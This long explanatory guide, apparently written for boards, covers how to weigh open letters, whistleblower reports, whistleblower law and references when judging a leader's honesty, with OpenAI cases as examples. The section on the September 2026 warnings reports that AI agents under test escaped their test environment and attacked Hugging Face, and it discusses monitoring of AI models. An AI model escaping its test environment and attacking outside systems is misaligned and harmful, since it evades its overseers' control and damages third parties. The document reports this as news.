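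A letter with only three signers gives a board much more to check. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety committee and two other oversight groups in October 2026, after their dismissal. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, responds in detail to the allegation that they mishandled sensitive information. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked IT to remove that access. She also says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni says directors and senior executives knew about his work with other companies.

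All three signers have an obvious interest in clearing their names, so a board should check their statements against the IT department's records and the executives' recollections before believing them. The signers don't accuse Altman of dishonesty, but they remind the committee that on 12 September he publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The committee can ask the evaluators whether he has kept that promise.

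### Why signatures arrive in a rush

Fortune (2023) reported just over 500 signatures on the 2023 letter, and the count reached 747 later that day. Support can spread this fast because people agree, but two theories explain how it can also spread among people who know little or privately disagree.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explains information cascades with a model in which people decide one after another. Each person has a private clue about the right choice and can see what earlier people did, but not their clues. Suppose that employees should sign an open letter if the board was wrong to dismiss the chief executive, and that each employee's clue is correct 70% of the time. The first employee follows their own clue. If the first two both sign, the third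 should sign whatever their own clue, because the two signatures together outweigh it. The fourth employee then faces the same choice as the third, and so does everyone after that.

The third and later signatures add no new information. If people toss a coin whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd in this example settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time. A majority vote among 700 people who each relied on their own clue would almost never be wrong.

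The economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misstate what they want in public because they would lose friends, standing or work by being honest. Suppose a company has 100 employees. One will sign an open letter whatever happens, a second will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 sign, although 99 of them would never have signed first. But if the second employee is away that day, the letter gets only one signature.

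Both theories predict that signatures will speed up once people can see the count, but they differ on what the late signers think. In a cascade, late signers believe what they sign because they trust the judgment of those who signed earlier, and a convincing new fact can change their minds quickly. Under preference falsification, the most eager people sign first and the doubters last, often after a colleague has pressed them to sign. The doubters will give a different answer in private or once the pressure has gone. A board can therefore learn more from a confidential survey a week later than from the speed of signing alone. The survey should ask separately whether employees want the leader to stay and whether they think the leader told the directors the truth.

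The evidence from OpenAI fits parts of both theories. In a cascade, people see what others do but have to guess why. Colleagues could see that Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, now wanted him back, and could reasonably have concluded that the board's case had collapsed. Field reports that Murati cited his signature to a Microsoft executive as a sign that the directors were close to resigning. But by his own account, Sutskever signed to save the company, so anyone who took his signature as a correction of his memo was mistaken.

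Sutskever and Murati may not have falsified any preference either, if they sincerely wanted Altman to return. Murati's silence about her own role is closer to what Kuran described. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed significantly to Altman's dismissal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But Toner lost her board seat in the affair and has her own reasons to blame Murati.

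Money complicates both explanations. The basic cascade model assumes that nobody gains or loses from what other people choose, but OpenAI's employees had a financial stake in each other's choices. Once most of the staff were ready to leave, anyone who stayed would own shares in a company that was losing most of its staff. An employee who privately agreed with the board might still have signed because so many others had.

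### How many opinions 700 signatures contain

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent opinions that a group of related opinions is worth:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of signers and *ρ* is the average correlation between two signers' errors of judgment. *ρ* is 0 if signers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors. The result is the number of independent people whose average opinion would be equally reliable.

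| Signers | Effective number if *ρ* is 0.05 | Effective number if *ρ* is 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 700 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 1,134 | 20 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent signers can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between signers, however many people sign. At a correlation of 0.3, 700 signers provide only slightly more evidence than 12 do. Organisers who spend a second day collecting names are mostly showing how much support they have, which may be what they want, but a reader trying to learn the truth gains almost nothing from the extra names.

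Nobody can measure *ρ* from one letter. It was probably well above 0.05 in November 2023, because OpenAI's employees had read the same short statement from the board, had talked to one another all weekend and were waiting for the same share sale.

The formula also leaves out several things that can matter more than *ρ*. It assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth, but the share sale pushed nearly everyone's judgment in the same direction, and adding more employees with shares doesn't correct for that. It gives an engineer who joined in October as much weight as Murati and ignores everyone who declined to sign. Most importantly, it doesn't account for whether the opinions are about the right question. Nineteen independent opinions that the board behaved badly would not address whether Altman misled it over the safety panel.

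### Questions to ask of any letter

1. **Who could have signed?** The 747 signers in 2023 were 97% of OpenAI's staff. The 330 OpenAI employees on the early list for "Pacing the Frontier" came from a workforce of thousands, so they can't speak for the majority. Four companies supplied 1,116 of the 1,134 signers on that list, which leaves at most 18 for every other company, including xAI. A reader would need to know whether the organisers had contacted xAI's staff before drawing any conclusion from this.

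2. **Who did not sign?** At a point when about 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter, an informal count found that only five of nine employees who had written a paper on interpreting language models had done so. If each had a 90% chance of signing, so low a number would occur less than 1% of the time. But a company of 770 contains about 85 groups of nine, so there is a fair chance that at least one would look like this by luck, and some of the authors may have signed later. As with departures, a board should choose the group before looking at the names. The people who prepare its papers would be a good choice, since they are more likely to know what the leader told the directors.

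3. **What did signing cost, and what did refusing cost?** A signature is good evidence when it would be expensive for someone who didn't believe the letter. In 2023 refusing was probably the more expensive choice, so the 23 employees who had not signed by Monday night might have been worth a private conversation.

4. **Who drafted it, and who collected the names?** An employee can ignore a link from a colleague more easily than a request from a manager. The board should ask for the early drafts, and find out whether the leader or anyone close to the leader saw them.

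5. **Which sentences report something that a signer saw?** In the 2023 letter, staff wrote that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Only the people in that conversation could know whether this was true, and the other signers were repeating it. A reviewer should find out who was there and interview them separately. If four people heard the remark, the letter has four witnesses to it, even with 747 signatures.

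## Assessing a whistleblower's account

Unlike most people who sign an open letter, a whistleblower usually claims to have at least one new fact, and often reports it alone. Before a board looks into the details, it helps to know how often such reports turn out to be right.

### How often reports prove correct

Many companies give staff a hotline for reporting misconduct. NAVEX, an American company that runs such hotlines, publishes yearly figures from thousands of organisations. In 2023 and 2024, the median organisation substantiated about 45% of reports, meaning that an investigation found them wholly or partly correct. The figure was a little over 40% at the start of the decade.

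The other 55% weren't necessarily false. An investigator who finds no records and hears a firm denial may close a true report as unsubstantiated, and investigators sometimes confirm false ones. The rate therefore depends on the investigators as well as the reports:

Substantiation rate = true share × chance of confirming a true report + false share × chance of confirming a false report

Suppose that investigators confirm 70% of true reports and 10% of false ones. If they confirm 45% of all reports, then about 58% of the reports were true. Now suppose that 58% of reports about chief executives are also true, but that investigators are nervous about accusing the boss and confirm only 30% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. They then confirm only 18% of all reports, although the reports are just as likely to be true. A board that hears that only one of the last ten complaints about the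 chief executive was confirmed should ask who investigated them.

The NAVEX figure also covers every kind of complaint, and the largest category is workplace conduct, such as bullying and discrimination. Nobody appears to publish a rate for claims that a chief executive misled a board.

A director who starts from 45% shouldn't then raise that figure because of the report. The 45% already describes reports that someone has made, so it replaces the earlier calculation, in which one colleague's accusation raised a 20% suspicion to 43%. The two results are close only by coincidence, since the 43% came from invented numbers.

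Most tips to public agencies produce no result. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. That is about one award for every 530 tips, but the rest were not necessarily false, because the SEC pays only when a tip leads to a large penalty, which usually takes years.

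People often misread another figure, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 frauds against employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, about three times as many as internal audit did, and just over half of the tips came from employees. This is good evidence that companies need tips to catch fraud, but it doesn't show how often tips are right, because the association collected only cases that investigators believed were real frauds.

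### Studies of whistleblowers and the companies they accuse

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

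The same study also provides evidence about paying whistleblowers. American law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, which does a lot of business with healthcare companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. If rewards mainly attracted false accusations, healthcare should also have had more baseless cases, but the three economists found no evidence that it did. The rewards seem to have persuaded people who knew about fraud to report it when they would otherwise have kept quiet.

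In *Whistle-Blowing* (2010), Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal studied what happened to companies after employees accused them of financial misconduct. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around the news, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that managers had manipulated earnings. The accused companies later corrected their accounts and faced shareholder lawsuits more often than similar, unaccused companies. The accusations themselves may have caused some of this, since lawyers read the news and auditors look harder at a company in trouble. But auditors can't make a company correct accounts that were right, so on average the employees' accusations probably had some basis.

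Frequent internal reports are a better sign than many directors assume. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million hotline reports from about a thousand listed American companies. Each standard deviation of extra hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and about 20% less paid in settlements. Reports may let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may encourage people to report. Either way, a board shouldn't panic when complaints rise after it opens a new channel.

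Stubben and Welch also compared first-hand reports with second-hand ones, and found that managers were nearly 50% more likely to substantiate the second-hand reports. This is surprising, because courts and most people prefer eyewitnesses. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of report tend to be about different things. An employee's first-hand report is often about their own treatment, which may come down to one person's word against another's, while a second-hand report is more often about theft or false accounts, which leave records. A board therefore shouldn't dismiss an account just because it is second-hand, and that includes the file Sutskever compiled with a lot of help from others. It should still look for the person who witnessed the event, since the result doesn't show that hearing about something makes someone a better witness to it.

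### When motive matters

Accused leaders often respond that the accuser is bitter, wants money or has just lost a job. Any of these may be true, and it helps to consider how each would affect the strength of the evidence.

In the earlier example, a colleague's accusation had a likelihood ratio of 3, from chances of 30% and 10%. If the colleague had a grudge, those chances might rise to 60% and 40%, because someone who is angry is more likely to report real misconduct and also more likely to exaggerate or invent it. The ratio would then fall to 1.5, and the accusation would raise the director's suspicion from 20% to only 27%.

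Suppose instead that the colleague hands over an email in which an employee tells the chief executive that the safety panel has not met. Perhaps such an email would exist in 40% of cases where the chief executive misled the board and in 2% of cases where the chief executive did not. If *d* is the chance that the colleague would hand it over:

Likelihood ratio = (0.40 × *d*) / (0.02 × *d*) = 20

The colleague's willingness to share the email, *d*, cancels out of the calculation. An angry colleague may have a *d* of 90% and a loyal one a *d* of 5%, but the email raises the suspicion from 20% to 83% in either case.

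Motive can still matter, because the colleague may have forged the email or left out the next message in the thread, which says that the panel met that afternoon. A board can check for both by getting the whole thread from the company's servers, and then it no longer needs to consider the colleague's character.

Beri and Baker's cases suggest that mixed motives are normal even among whistleblowers who were right. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, and the researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each. Because whistleblowers like to give noble reasons, they tried to correct for this by also checking other people's accounts.

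| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 |

Of the 30 people, 26 had moral motives and 10 had grudges, so at least six had both. Money could have been the sole motive for only one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud and was right.

A board can't use these numbers to estimate how often a person with a grudge is wrong. The lists contain famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so they leave out anyone who made up a story out of spite and got nowhere. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems. The cases do show that a grudge and a true report often go together.

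Other findings help answer objections that a board is likely to hear. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but many took months, so a delay is weak evidence that someone invented the account. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Such a person may know more than anyone else but also have a reason to shift the blame.

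Half of the 30 cases went first to somebody inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually went to somebody outside it. A board that reads an accusation in the press should therefore look for an earlier version in its own files. An employee's email from March can't have been revenge for a dismissal in October. Comparing the email with the press version also shows how much, if at all, the accusation has become more serious.

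### The warnings reported in September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September The New York Times reported that two employees had warned senior executives months earlier. The report appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In emails, the two said they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models would come out on time.

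Reporters saw the messages, so it hardly matters whether the two employees disliked their bosses. The employees also wrote them before the attack, which rules out hindsight. Their statement that OpenAI added no security measures is weaker, because it rests on their word and another team could have made changes without telling them. It is also slightly unfair to say the executives "ignored" the advice, since they replied and turned it down.

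A board would want to know how many other warnings staff sent that year. If safety researchers raise fifty concerns before every release, one of them will probably seem to have predicted any accident that follows. This warning was at least about a relevant problem, the company's monitoring. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement in October that when it replayed the July incident with new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the new monitors work, because engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what to look for. But it is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped, as the employees had argued.

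What OpenAI said afterwards has more to do with trustworthiness than its policy of testing quickly to meet a release date. In August a group of legislators led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the attack. They complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs and asked for a detailed account of events, including any potential negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter, dated 29 October, the legislators pointed out that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings.

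Warnings that executives rejected are plainly relevant to negligence. But to call the omission dishonest, a board would have to show that whoever approved the reply knew about the emails. The published accounts don't name Altman among the executives who received the emails. A board could settle most of this by reading the drafts of the reply and searching for the emails in the inboxes of the people who worked on it. The legislators' second letter cites The New York Times, so it isn't a second source for the warnings.

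### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, are a harder case because most of the evidence is still assertion. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

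The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told reporters it had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October it denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the broader claim OpenAI made with that denial: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns".

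OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). This is weak evidence against the company, because employers with a good case also tend to keep personnel matters private.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that he never got the reason in writing. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is his interpretation of other people's motives, so it deserves less weight than what he can say about his own conduct.

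Later reports added a different outside contact. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many people who work on sensitive subjects use disappearing messages out of habit. The deletion also removed the best evidence for both sides, so if the chats were innocent, the researchers can no longer produce them to prove it.

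The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both accept that the three dealt with outsiders, and that working with outsiders on safety is legitimate. OpenAI praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It also endorsed their main technical request, that companies keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing. These are the points in dispute:

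| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Records that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did Korbak tell METR too much? | Has not publicly tied the dismissals to METR | He says this was the reason he heard | His messages to METR, METR's contract, notes of the meeting |
| Did any of them give Greenblatt confidential information? | Reportedly found disappearing messages | They say they gave none to anyone outside | Notes of the phone check, surviving messages, Greenblatt's account |
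| Did Balesni have permission for his outside work? | Says the three broke clear policies | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | His updates to managers, and the documents before and after editing |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | Has given no details in public | She had access for recruiting and reported a mistake within minutes | Access logs, her requests to IT, the executive's account |
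| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Staff were still developing some of them | Dated policies, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same |

The dispute about Balesni may be narrower than it looks. If he removed what he thought was sensitive before sharing a document, both sides could be describing the same document and disagreeing only about whether what remained was confidential. Someone who knew the subject could read both versions in an afternoon.

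Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on a supposed change in the design of OpenAI's models. They say the article damaged their work. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them. If the memo played any part in the decision, a fair investigator would have asked them about it, so the board should check the investigation file to see whether they were asked and how they answered.

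Even if every allegation is true, the board still has to ask why OpenAI dismissed the three instead of warning them. An employer can have a valid complaint and still be using it as a pretext. OpenAI was accused of this once before, after it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Its official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. By his account, the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason for "a firing and not a warning". *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a commentary from that summer, concludes that this would amount to retaliation if his statements are true. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

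Aschenbrenner's account is evidence against OpenAI's claim in October 2026 that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The notes of his dismissal meeting, if they exist, would show whether anyone gave him that as the reason. One such dismissal would make the claim false, but it wouldn't show what happened to Korbak, Balesni and Wang two years later.

None of the published accounts shows that Altman decided on the dismissals, so a finding of retaliation would not by itself implicate him. The board would need to know who approved them and what that person had read. It can more easily check whether Altman kept his promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access. After the researchers reminded the company of that promise, OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. The dates and terms of those contracts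 will show how much access the evaluators got.

Twenty House Democrats, again led by Casar, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. These are good questions, but a letter from legislators can't force a company to answer. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI's board, however, could demand the investigation file tomorrow, and an outside lawyer who had never worked for the management could probably read it within a week.

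### Which disclosures the law protects

Whether the law protects a colleague from being fired for reporting a leader depends on what they report, whom they tell and sometimes what their job is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for frontier AI companies. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate, but the law doesn't mention reporters.

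California's AI law also covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak would probably have qualified, but a finance manager who saw the chief executive alter a safety report might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An older California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a statute or regulation, so the finance manager would have some protection if the altered report broke one.

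If a protected employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule suits dismissals with mixed motives, like the one Aschenbrenner describes. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Directors who have never received this information should ask for it.

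The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, former staff and directors. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and their motives are irrelevant. They can go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company.

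The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and a companion bill followed in the House. The act would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal securities law does protect employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if only to a manager. Employees of private companies generally have to report to the SEC to be protected.

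All these laws protect reports of specific breaches or dangers, but a leader can be dishonest without causing either. The table applies the American rules to invented cases.

| What the colleague reports | Likely protection |
| --- | --- |
| The company hid a safety incident that it had to report to California | Good under SB 53 for safety staff, and under the older law for others |
| The chief executive told investors that a model had passed a test it failed | Good if the colleague goes to the SEC |
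| The company published a false account of how it manages catastrophic risk | Good for safety staff, because SB 53 forbids such statements unless they were reasonable and in good faith |
| The chief executive told directors that a safety panel had approved a feature when it had not | Doubtful, unless the feature was dangerous enough or the lie also broke a statute |
| The chief executive promised a safety team computing power and never meant to deliver it | Probably none |
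| The chief executive promised two colleagues authority over each other | None |

A board should worry most about the fourth case. An officer who deliberately lies to directors may breach a duty to the company, which can sue over it. But that duty comes largely from court decisions, while whistleblower laws mostly cover breaches of statutes and regulations. So the employee who told Toner's colleague McCauley about the release in India might have had no claim if OpenAI had fired them for it.

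A board can close much of this gap without waiting for Congress. It can adopt a policy that protects anyone who reports in good faith that an executive has misled the directors, whether or not the statement broke a law. It can also require the board's approval before the company dismisses anyone who has made such a report in the past year. The policy should be part of the employment contract, so that an employee can enforce it.

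Legal protection is a poor guide to whether a whistleblower's report is true. The laws protect employees who had reasonable grounds for a report, even if it turns out to be wrong. Conversely, a researcher who breaks a confidentiality agreement to show a reporter an email may lose the job and the lawsuit even if the email is genuine.

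## Asking for references

A board can ask a leader's colleagues for references without waiting for one of them to resign, sign a letter or report wrongdoing. Employers mostly collect references when they hire, but a board can also use them to review a sitting chief executive, and an investor can collect them before investing.

If the board picks the referees and asks them all the same questions, it doesn't have to rely on volunteers with strong feelings. It can also compare the answers and count the refusals. But a referee asked only about safety tests may never mention that the leader misled investors.

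### What references predict

Psychologists call a measure valid to the extent that it predicts what its users want to know. They have tested references almost entirely on how well they predict job performance, so a board that cares about honesty has to apply the results with some caution.

The figure people still cite most comes from *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Across ten correlations covering 5,389 people, reference checks correlated 0.26 with supervisors' later ratings. Hunter and Hunter had adjusted this figure upward to allow for errors in those ratings. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) gives the unadjusted figure as 0.19.

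A correlation of 0.26 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of 100 people with better than average references would turn out better than average at the job, compared with 50 by chance.

Nobody has shown that references predict honesty as well as they predict performance. But suppose they do, and that a fifth of leaders are untrustworthy. Better-than-average references would then lower a director's estimate of the chance that a leader is untrustworthy from 20% to about 14%, and worse-than-average references would raise it to about 26%. Either change is worth a few hours of phone calls, but neither is large enough to settle whether the leader can be trusted.

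Newer research has hardly changed the estimate. Aamodt and Williams obtained 0.29 after adjustment in a 2005 meta-analysis, and QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), a summary of the evidence for child welfare agencies, still relied on the 1984 figure. It also pointed out that employers' reference checks vary widely, from a five-minute call about dates to an hour of questions. An average across all of these checks may understate what a careful board could learn.

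Written recommendations do no better. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters predicted students' later performance only weakly. They did add some information about who would finish a degree, which depends a lot on motivation and which grades and test scores predict badly. *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a psychologist's commentary on NeoAcademic, cautions that most of these estimates combine only five or six studies. It also notes that a letter may reflect the writer's personality more than the applicant's ability.

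Structured checks, which ask every referee the same questions about the job, look more promising. Paul Taylor and colleagues tested a telephone version in 2004 and found that it modestly predicted supervisors' later ratings. Hedricks, Robie and Oswald (2013), in *Web-based Multisource Reference Checking*, studied an online questionnaire sent to several referees per candidate. The answers helped predict which new staff would later lose their jobs, but not which would choose to leave. That is encouraging for a board, because the reasons employers remove people are closer to what a board fears than the reasons people quit. However, Hedricks worked for a company that sells such questionnaires, and many people lose their jobs through incompetence rather than dishonesty.

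In the right conditions, colleagues' ratings can do much better than a correlation of 0.26. In Hunter and Hunter's analysis, ratings by peers correlated 0.49 with supervisors' ratings, across 31 studies and 8,202 people. Most of these peers were in the armed forces or at police academies, where they rated everyone in their group, so nobody could pick only friendly raters. It also helped that the peers had watched people who were already trained for the job, and had more evidence than a typical referee. Still, the result is a good reason for a board to choose the referees itself.

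One of those studies shows how much the value of a rating depends on what the rater has seen. It covered 324 US Navy midshipmen, who rated one another after summer cruises and after academic terms. The cruise ratings were worse predictors, with an average correlation of 0.23 against 0.30 for the term ratings, even though a cruise is more like a naval officer's later work than a classroom is. On board, the men worked in different parts of the ship and saw little of one another, while in class everyone could watch everyone else. An impressive former colleague who attended two meetings a year with a chief executive is probably a poorer referee than an obscure one who attended meetings with them every week.

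### How far colleagues agree

If two referees who know a leader equally well give opposite answers, either at least one has misjudged the leader or they saw the leader behave differently. Researchers measure how well raters agree by the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people, which they call reliability.

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) reports that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlate 0.52 on average. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) raises this estimate to 0.65, using 132 samples. The estimate is 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. Managers' work is harder to judge, perhaps because so much of it consists of conversations and decisions whose results take years to appear.

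A chief executive has no supervisor except the board, so most referees will be peers and subordinates, who agree with one another less than supervisors do. In a 1997 meta-analysis, James Conway and Allen Huffcutt put the reliability of one peer's rating at 0.37 and one subordinate's at 0.30. Greguras and Robie (1998) studied 153 managers rated by supervisors, peers and subordinates, and found little agreement within any of the three groups. They concluded that such ratings need more raters than companies usually recruit.

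Those studies were mainly about performance. For personality, the best summary is *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which combines ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. When two work colleagues rated the same person, their scores correlated between 0.28 and 0.37, depending on the trait. Strangers who had only watched a short video or shared a brief task agreed with each other about as well as colleagues did on some traits, and slightly better on how outgoing someone was. But people can agree and still be wrong, and Connelly and Ones suspect that strangers agree partly because they fall back on the same stereotypes.

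They also found that knowing someone closely improved accuracy much more than seeing them often. A finance chief who worked through a crisis with the chief executive may therefore judge them better than a colleague who has worked near them for years. But closeness helped very little with traits that people strongly approve or disapprove of, such as being kind and cooperative. People try to hide behaviour that others would condemn, and friends' opinions of how agreeable someone is may depend on how much they like that person. Honesty was not one of the five traits in the analysis, but it is hard to think of a trait that people approve or disapprove of more strongly. A board therefore shouldn't assume that a close colleague would have noticed if a leader were dishonest.

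*Moral character in the workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) is more encouraging. The psychologists followed employees for three months, regularly asking them what they had done at work. Employees who scored low on measures of moral character, such as how guilty they would feel about hurting others, did more harm at work and helped less, according to both their own reports and their co-workers'. Colleagues therefore do notice some of what a board wants to know. However, the character scores came from the employees' own answers, and a chief executive whose job depended on the questionnaire would have a reason to lie that these employees did not.

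One referee's opinion is a noisy measurement, like one occasion in a leader's record, and averaging helps in the same way. The Spearman–Brown formula, with referees in place of occasions, gives the reliability of their average rating:

| Referees | If one rating has reliability 0.3 | If one rating has reliability 0.57 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
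| 10 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

If each subordinate's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of five subordinates' ratings has a reliability of (5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.68. If another five subordinates rated the same group of leaders, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.68.

*Reference Checking*, a guide from the US government's personnel office (OPM), recommends talking to at least three referees for about 20 minutes each. That is sensible when choosing between finalists for an ordinary post. But if the referees are subordinates, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of only 0.56, and few boards would want to judge a chief executive on that. Talking to ten would take the board less than a week.

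### Errors that more referees cannot remove

The formula treats everything raters have in common as information about the person they are rating, so it counts a shared mistake as agreement.

Shared financial interests can bias referees, just as they can bias people who sign an open letter. Suppose an accurate score for a leader's honesty is 5 out of 10, but rising share prices add 2 points to every colleague's rating. As the board averages more ratings, the score gets closer to 7, and the board becomes more confident in a number that is 2 points too high.

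Hunter and Hunter describe what may be a real example. Many companies use assessment centres, where trained observers watch managers do exercises and rate them. Richard Klimoski and William Strickland followed 140 managers for three years after such an assessment. The ratings correlated 0.34 with the grade each manager had reached and 0.37 with supervisors' later opinions of their potential, but had almost no correlation (−0.02) with supervisors' opinions of their performance. One explanation is that the observers and the senior executives shared an idea of what a good manager looks like, and both rewarded people who matched it. With 140 managers the figures are imprecise, and larger reviews found that assessment centres do predict performance. Assessment centres still predict promotion better, which is consistent with the people in charge sharing a stereotype.

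In technology companies, investors and staff expect a founder to be bold, certain and inclined to claim slightly more than the facts support. They may forgive or even admire an exaggeration that would worry an auditor. A board that asked twenty of them about a chief executive's honesty could get twenty similar answers that all share the same error.

The remedy is to ask people whose errors are likely to differ. Someone who left the company and sold their shares has no stake in its success, and an outside evaluator who tests its models may care more about accuracy than boldness. Conway and Huffcutt found that subordinates' ratings correlated only about 0.22 with supervisors' ratings, which is lower than the agreement within either group. The two groups see different behaviour and want different things from a manager. Bednall (2024) similarly argues in *Will checking character references really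 help you find the best candidate* that disagreement between referees can reveal how someone behaves in different settings. A board should record each group's answers separately before averaging them, because the average may hide useful disagreement between the groups.

### Why referees are generous

The commonest shared error is leniency. Referees tend to describe people as better than they are, and they have several reasons to.

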